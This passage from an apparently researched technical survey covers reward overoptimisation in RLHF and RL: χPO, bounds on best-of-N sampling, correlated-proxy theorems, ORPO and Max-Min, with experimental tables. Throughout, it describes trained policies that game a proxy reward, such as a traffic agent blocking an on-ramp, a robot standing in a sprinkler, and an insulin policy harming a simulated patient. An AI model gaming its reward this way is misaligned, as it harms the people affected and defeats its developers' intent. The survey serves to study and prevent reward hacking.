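Choosing β is harder because the best value depends on C*, and therefore on which policy the developer hopes to match. If C* is unknown, a default β gives a guarantee that grows with C* instead of √C*. Huang and colleagues prove that when the candidate policies come from a set of reward models, some single β gives the √C* rate against all policies at once, but they do not know how to find it from data.

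The guarantee also fails if people's preferences do not follow from a reward. For example, a group of raters might prefer answer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The usual goal is then a minimax winner, a policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with a density ratio of at most 2. Yet any learning method, with any amount of data, falls short by at least a fixed amount on one of the two problems. This is because the learner also has to know how the winner fares against rivals that the data may not cover.

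For such preferences, the paper proposes an iterative version of χPO, in which the policy repeatedly trains against its previous version. Its guarantee requires the data to cover, for every policy, some rival that does almost as well against that policy as the strongest rival does. This requirement is stronger than single-policy coverage but weaker than coverage of every policy.

### Tests on language models

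Huang and colleagues compared χPO and DPO on TL;DR, a dataset for summarising Reddit posts. They started from Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, and had GPT-4o judge how often the trained models' summaries beat a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

| β | Epochs (passes over the data) | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
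| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was far more stable, especially at the small β, where the density ratio under DPO is practically unlimited. But the same β gives a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policy did stay closer to the reference policy. Between the best setting of each method, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, less than the standard error of either. χPO did not prevent overoptimisation entirely either, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by about eight points between the second and fourth epochs. With one small model and one task, the experiment supports χPO's robustness to poor settings more than a higher peak.

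A later test was less favourable to χPO. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, compared it with their own method, PEPO. PEPO trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data, then combines them so that an answer is likely only if it is likely under all of them. They measured win rates against the initial model on the AlpacaEval2 benchmark, using each method's best epoch. With Llama-3-8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons and χPO 70.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%.

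The training data came from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from many language models, including GPT-4. χPO's guarantee did not apply because it assumes that the answers come from the reference policy. With other data, χPO penalises distance from the wrong distribution. Barla and colleagues report that the gap narrows when the reference policy generates the data, but they tested this only on a small synthetic problem.

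PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing the data distribution or C*. However, it covers only the case where the learner treats every prompt and answer separately, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is extremely large for text. Proving a guarantee for general policies when the data distribution is unknown remains an open problem. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or must stay private.

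### Why the rate cannot be improved

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by generating several answers and choosing among them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how good the chosen answer can be when the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that for any selection method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value possible for that prompt, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least

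¼·√(C·ε²).

A simplified construction shows where this rate comes from. Suppose two separate groups of answers each have probability 1/C under the reference policy, and the reward model scores every answer zero, but the answers in one group actually have a reward of √C·ε. The mean squared error is then (1/C) · C·ε² = ε², as required. A policy that answers only from the rewarded group has a coverage coefficient of C and earns √C·ε. A method that relies only on the scores can't tell the two groups apart, so in one of the two possible cases it earns at most half as much.

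A chi-squared penalty with the best β guarantees a shortfall of at most 2√C·ε, eight times the lower bound. Other methods could therefore reduce the constant, but none can improve on the √C·ε rate without more information about the errors.

### Why best-of-N sampling gets worse

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, so the chance of returning any particular answer is at most N times its probability under that policy. The density ratio and C are therefore both at most N. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the average error in the chosen answer's score is at most √N·ε. When no two answers have the same score, C is exactly N²/(2N−1), or about N/2, while the KL divergence is about log N − 1. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates multiplies C by about 100 but adds only about 4.6 to the KL divergence.

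Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and the reward model scores them 1. Another one in 10,000 answers is wrong but scores 1.01, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then about 0.01.

| N | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a fooling answer | √N·ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
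| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 1.00 |

The first hundred candidates almost always include a correct answer. After that, adding candidates only makes it more likely that the reward model gives a high score to an incorrect one.

Huang, Block and colleagues capture both effects in one bound. Leaving out constants, the shortfall relative to a policy with coefficient C* is at most

R_max·C*·log(R_max/ε)/N + √N·ε.

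Even at the best N, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, and best-of-N sampling provably can't do better in general. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring the other factors. The cause is that N must be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N does achieve a shortfall of order ε, up to logarithms, if the policy to match has a moderate maximum density ratio.

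*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term hacking threshold for the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward. It describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward can rise and then fall in this way, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### Selection with a chi-squared penalty

Huang, Block and colleagues separate the two jobs with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to sample from the policy that maximises E_P[r̂] − (β/2)·χ², whose density ratio is

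w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β).

The number λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method has three steps:

1. Generate N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which w averages 1 over these answers.
3. Go through a fresh set of answers and accept each with a probability proportional to w. Return the first one accepted.

Because w grows only linearly with the score, this takes about R_max/β answers, up to a logarithmic factor. Sampling the same way from the best policy under a KL penalty could take e^(R_max/β) answers. With the best β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C*·ε²), which matches the lower bound.

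In the example above, β = 0.1 gives correct answers a density ratio of about 10 and answers that fool the reward model a ratio of about 10.1. The method then returns a correct answer about 99.9% of the time, and generating more candidates doesn't change this. In general, if the method's accuracy starts above the guarantee, it may still fall as N grows, but not below the guarantee.

In their main comparison, Huang, Block and colleagues generated answers with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini alone, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N with N = 8,192. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

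| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences were within the margin of error, which was about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers used the best β for it and a fixed, large N for best-of-N.

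They suggest that these tasks leave little room for improvement because each answer is either right or wrong. If a policy gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, each has the same density ratio. C then equals the maximum ratio, and a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference on tasks such as writing proofs, where the quality of the reasoning also matters.

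In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider the chi-squared method too conservative. It penalises all unusual answers, even those the reward model scores correctly, so it can reject good ones. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound has the same weakness.

Their alternative trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network reproduces them poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the method subtracts the network's error from each answer's score. They prove that this beats best-of-N sampling in a simplified linear setting, under strong assumptions, but give no worst-case guarantee like the one based on C.

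The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512, while accuracy with the corrected scores peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the network's training data, best-of-N accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and accuracy with the corrected scores fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%, so the reward model's scores lowered accuracy on those tasks.

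## Reward hacking with a proxy that correlates with the true reward

The bounds on learned rewards start from the difference between the learned and the true reward. For many hand-written rewards, this difference is not defined. For example, the designer of a traffic controller might reward average speed when the real goal is short commutes, but speed and commute time have different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses the correlation between the two rewards, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how much true reward an optimised policy can lose.

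### The definition

Let Q be the occupancy measure of a reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy, and let P be the occupancy measure of the optimised policy. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from Q. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy.

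The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but few people would call that hacking. The comparison with the reference policy means that a mediocre policy doesn't count as hacking if it still beats the reference policy.

In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed parks a car on the ramp. Highway traffic then never slows down for merging cars, while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure can't be predicted from the correlation under normal driving.

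A stricter definition would require the proxy to be within some distance c of the true reward in every situation. The two averages would then differ by at most c under any policy. This requirement is unrealistic, as the blocked ramp shows, because commute times there grow without limit while the average speed stays high. Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed another strict notion in 2022, the "unhackable" proxy, but found that a proxy meets it only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Correlation under Q allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never enters.

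Learned rewards also fit the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error under Q is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then its correlation r with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8.

### The theorem and its proof

Let G_true be the optimised policy's gain in average true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under Q. Let G_proxy be the same for the proxy. If P ≪ Q, then

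G_true ≥ (G_proxy − √((1−r²)·χ²)) / r,

where χ² is χ²(P‖Q). The proof applies the centred bound to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain.

1. Standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under Q. Call them Z (true) and Z̃ (proxy). Then E_P[Z] = G_true and E_P[Z̃] = G_proxy.
2. Let N = Z̃ − r·Z. Its mean under Q is 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r².
3. By the centred bound, E_P[N] ≤ √((1−r²)·χ²).
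4. Since E_P[N] = G_proxy − r·G_true, rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, so the square root is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A proxy gain of 1.8 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations. A proxy gain of 1.0 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. The theorem requires both rewards to have finite variance under Q but doesn't require light tails, so it also covers cases of catastrophic Goodhart where a KL penalty fails.

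Because Z̃ has variance 1, the centred bound also limits the proxy gain to G_proxy ≤ √χ². A policy is therefore guaranteed a positive gain in true reward only if its proxy gain exceeds a fraction √(1−r²) of the largest gain possible at its divergence from Q. This fraction is 87% for r = 0.5, 60% for r = 0.8 and 31% for r = 0.95.

Because of the ceiling on proxy gain, the largest true gain that the theorem can guarantee at a given χ² is smaller for a worse proxy, even though dividing by a smaller r would by itself increase it. At χ² = 4 the proxy gain is at most 2, so the largest guaranteed true gain is 0.54 for r = 0.5, 1.0 for r = 0.8 and 1.45 for r = 0.95.

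The theorem suggests maximising the average proxy reward minus λ·√χ², where λ is √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under Q. The penalty is zero for the reference policy, so the best policy under this objective scores at least the reference policy's average proxy reward. By the theorem, its true reward is then at least the reference policy's, which rules out hacking.

It does not guarantee any improvement. In a small counterexample from the paper, an agent chooses between two actions two thirds of the time and has no choice the rest of the time. The reference policy picks each action equally often.

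| Outcome | Reference policy | Better policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad action | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| No choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.5. Always taking the good action raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41, with a χ² of 2/3. At that χ², the bound guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the proxy gain is above 0.71, so the penalised objective is higher for the reference policy than for this better one. It is also higher for the reference policy than for any policy that moves only part of the way towards the good action.

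### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Developers usually penalise the divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. In a simulation of a patient with type 1 diabetes, this penalty can stay small while the new policy harms the patient. The policy sets insulin doses, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that is slightly more likely to give slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, to levels that are rare under the reference policy.

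Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based on the divergence between action distributions is safe in general. The result covers every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared, and every increasing function of one. For every r between 0 and 1, some environment contains a policy that beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

The construction has four states. With r = 0.5, the reference policy spends three quarters of its time in two states where the rewards agree. It splits the remaining time equally between state A, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, and state B, where the signs are reversed. An agent can move from A to B but not back. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and, at each step in A, the reference policy moves to B with probability 1% and the new policy with probability 2%. The share of time in B then rises from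 12.5% to 16.7%, so the true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and the proxy rises by the same amount.

The average KL divergence between the policies' actions is only about 0.0003. With γ = 0.999 and moving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the rewards change by almost the same amount, but the action divergence is ten times smaller. Whatever weight a developer gives the action divergence, the harmful policy will look better than the reference policy if the task is long enough. The χ² divergence between the state occupancy measures stays near 0.028 in both cases. Its penalty, √0.75 × √0.028, is about 0.14, which exceeds the proxy gain of 0.083, so the harmful policy scores below the reference policy under the occupancy penalty.

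In ordinary RLHF, the two divergences are equal because the state is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy does not affect which prompt comes next. When each token counts as an action, the two KL divergences are still equal up to a constant factor. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ when developers train language models as agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

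### ORPO

Penalising the occupancy measure is harder because nobody can write down its density ratio directly. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), turns the penalty into a change in the reward. Raising the probability of visiting a state-action pair increases λ·√χ² at the rate λ·w/√χ², where w is the pair's density ratio, so the algorithm subtracts that amount from the pair's proxy reward. Each round has four steps:

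1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the state-action pairs that each visits.
2. Train a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two sets of pairs apart. With perfect training, its output is log w.
3. Estimate χ² by averaging w − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Subtract the penalty from the proxy reward and update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

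Because w is the exponential of the discriminator's output, a small error in the output can become a very large error in the penalty. The algorithm therefore limits the size of the penalty and drops the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the limit, training failed with numerical errors. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. However, the limit weakens the penalty where the density ratio is largest, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm as run.

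### Experiments in five environments

Besides traffic and glucose control, the experiments cover three environments. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The RLHF experiment starts from a fine-tuned language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

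The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
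| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. In glucose control, action penalties prevented disastrous hacking but did not improve on the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy closed most of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

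The evidence that occupancy penalties work better than action penalties is stronger than the evidence that chi-squared works better than KL. In the pandemic simulation, KL on state occupancy did better than chi-squared (−10.24 against −10.68), though its results varied more between runs. In glucose control, the difference between the two occupancy penalties is small compared with their lead over action penalties. Chi-squared has a large advantage only in the tomato world.

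In RLHF, the medians for chi-squared and KL were close, but chi-squared was more reliable. With GPT-4o mini as judge, all five chi-squared runs beat the starting model in 52% to 54% of comparisons. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them hacked the reward.

These figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not know in practice, so the results across all weights are more informative about robustness. In RLHF, the trained policy beat the reference policy at five of the nine weights tried with chi-squared and at two with KL. The five chi-squared weights spanned a hundredfold range.

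In the full results for glucose control, the largest chi-squared weight equalled the proxy's standard deviation, which in theory rules out reward hacking for any positive correlation r. With the state-action penalty, however, the median true reward was −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem applies to the policy that maximises the exact objective, and training with an estimated density ratio may not find that policy.

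### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to derive the worst possible true reward, given the proxy and its correlation r with the true reward. Its method, Max-Min, trains the policy to maximize reward in that worst case. A shorter argument, which splits the true reward instead of the proxy, gives the same worst case.

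1. Write Z = r·Z̃ + √(1−r²)·U, where U has mean 0 and variance 1 under Q and is uncorrelated with the proxy.
2. Averaging under P gives G_true = r·G_proxy + √(1−r²)·E_P[U], and E_P[U] = E_Q[(w−1)·U].
3. The part of w − 1 that is proportional to the proxy is G_proxy·Z̃. It contributes nothing to this average, because U is uncorrelated with Z̃. The rest of w − 1 has variance χ² − G_proxy².
4. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the rest gives

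G_true ≥ r·G_proxy − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − G_proxy²).

Some true reward with correlation r to the proxy reaches this limit, so r, χ² and the proxy gain alone can't give a better bound. In the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, a proxy gain of 1.8 guarantees a true gain of 0.92 instead of 0.75. But both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, √(1−r²)·√χ², so the new bound guarantees larger improvements only for policies that the old bound already showed to be safe.

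At the largest possible proxy gain, √χ², the second term vanishes and the true gain is exactly r·√χ². This happens when the density ratio increases linearly with the proxy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) finds a similar relation for the common method of training a policy to imitate the actions it took in successful attempts. If a proxy defines success, the true improvement in each state is proportional to the correlation between the true and proxy advantages of the available actions, so a positive correlation gives some improvement.

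Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO updated its discriminator too few times in each round, so the penalty failed to keep the policy away from state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the worst-case reward has no lower limit. In traffic control, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in such pairs. Training the discriminator longer halved this share, and Max-Min, which also trains the discriminator longer, reduced the share to zero.

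The next table compares the two methods. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and exclude pairs that the reference policy never visits. True rewards are in each environment's own units, with glucose rewards in thousands.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
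| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5.31 million | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

Max-Min had better worst-case performance than ORPO in all five environments, as expected, because Liu and colleagues trained it for this and used the same measure to choose r. On the true reward, ORPO did better in three of the five environments. Max-Min beat the reference policy on that reward in all five, but ORPO's pandemic policy did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking.

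Every worst-case return in the table is negative, so the bound did not prove an improvement for any of these policies, even though nearly all of them improved. Guarantees were positive only under the stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A version of Max-Min built on this assumption had worst-case returns of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When Liu and colleagues allowed the true reward to use features absent from the proxy, these returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

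### An unknown correlation

Both methods need a value for r, which depends on the unknown true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining true rewards for a sample of state-action pairs and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 labelled pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 lowers the original theorem's guarantee in the running example from 0.75 to about 0.57. The interval also assumes roughly normal data, so it can fail to account for rare pairs on which the two rewards disagree badly.

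Guessing the value of r is risky. In the tomato world, Max-Min's true reward was between 6.7 and 8.2 for values of r from 0.2 to 0.6, but at most about 1 for r = 0.1 and for r from 0.7 to 0.9, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. In theory a smaller r is always safer, so the failure at 0.1 again suggests a problem with the training rather than the bound. When Liu and colleagues ran ORPO in this environment, it scored below 1 at penalty weights between 0.02 and 0.05, where Laidlaw and colleagues had reported about 8 to 8.6. The results may depend heavily on implementation details.

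### Good behaviour that the reference policy lacks

A penalty on distance from Q can block useful new behavior as well as reward hacking, and it rules out any improvement that requires a state-action pair the reference policy never visits.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often a penalty strong enough to stop hacking also blocks improvement. In each of four grid worlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a hacking policy and a policy that maximised the true reward. They checked whether any penalty weight would rank the true-reward policy first. Such a weight must be small enough for the true-reward policy's extra proxy reward to outweigh its penalty, but large enough to cancel the hacking policy's advantage.

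With policies that choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated value, the √χ² penalty had a suitable weight in all ten runs of one environment and in none of the runs of the other three. With policies that nearly always take the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable weight existed in six, four, three and none of the ten runs across the four environments. The KL penalty did no better overall. The test compares only three policies, so a penalised optimiser might still find some other safe improvement. However, the test does show that there is often no suitable weight for the policy one wants.

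Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that filters training data instead of penalising distance. Before learning from a surprising new experience, their algorithm simulates further training with and without it. It scores both resulting policies with its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data free of hacking, and it can't block an exploit that its reward estimates already favour.
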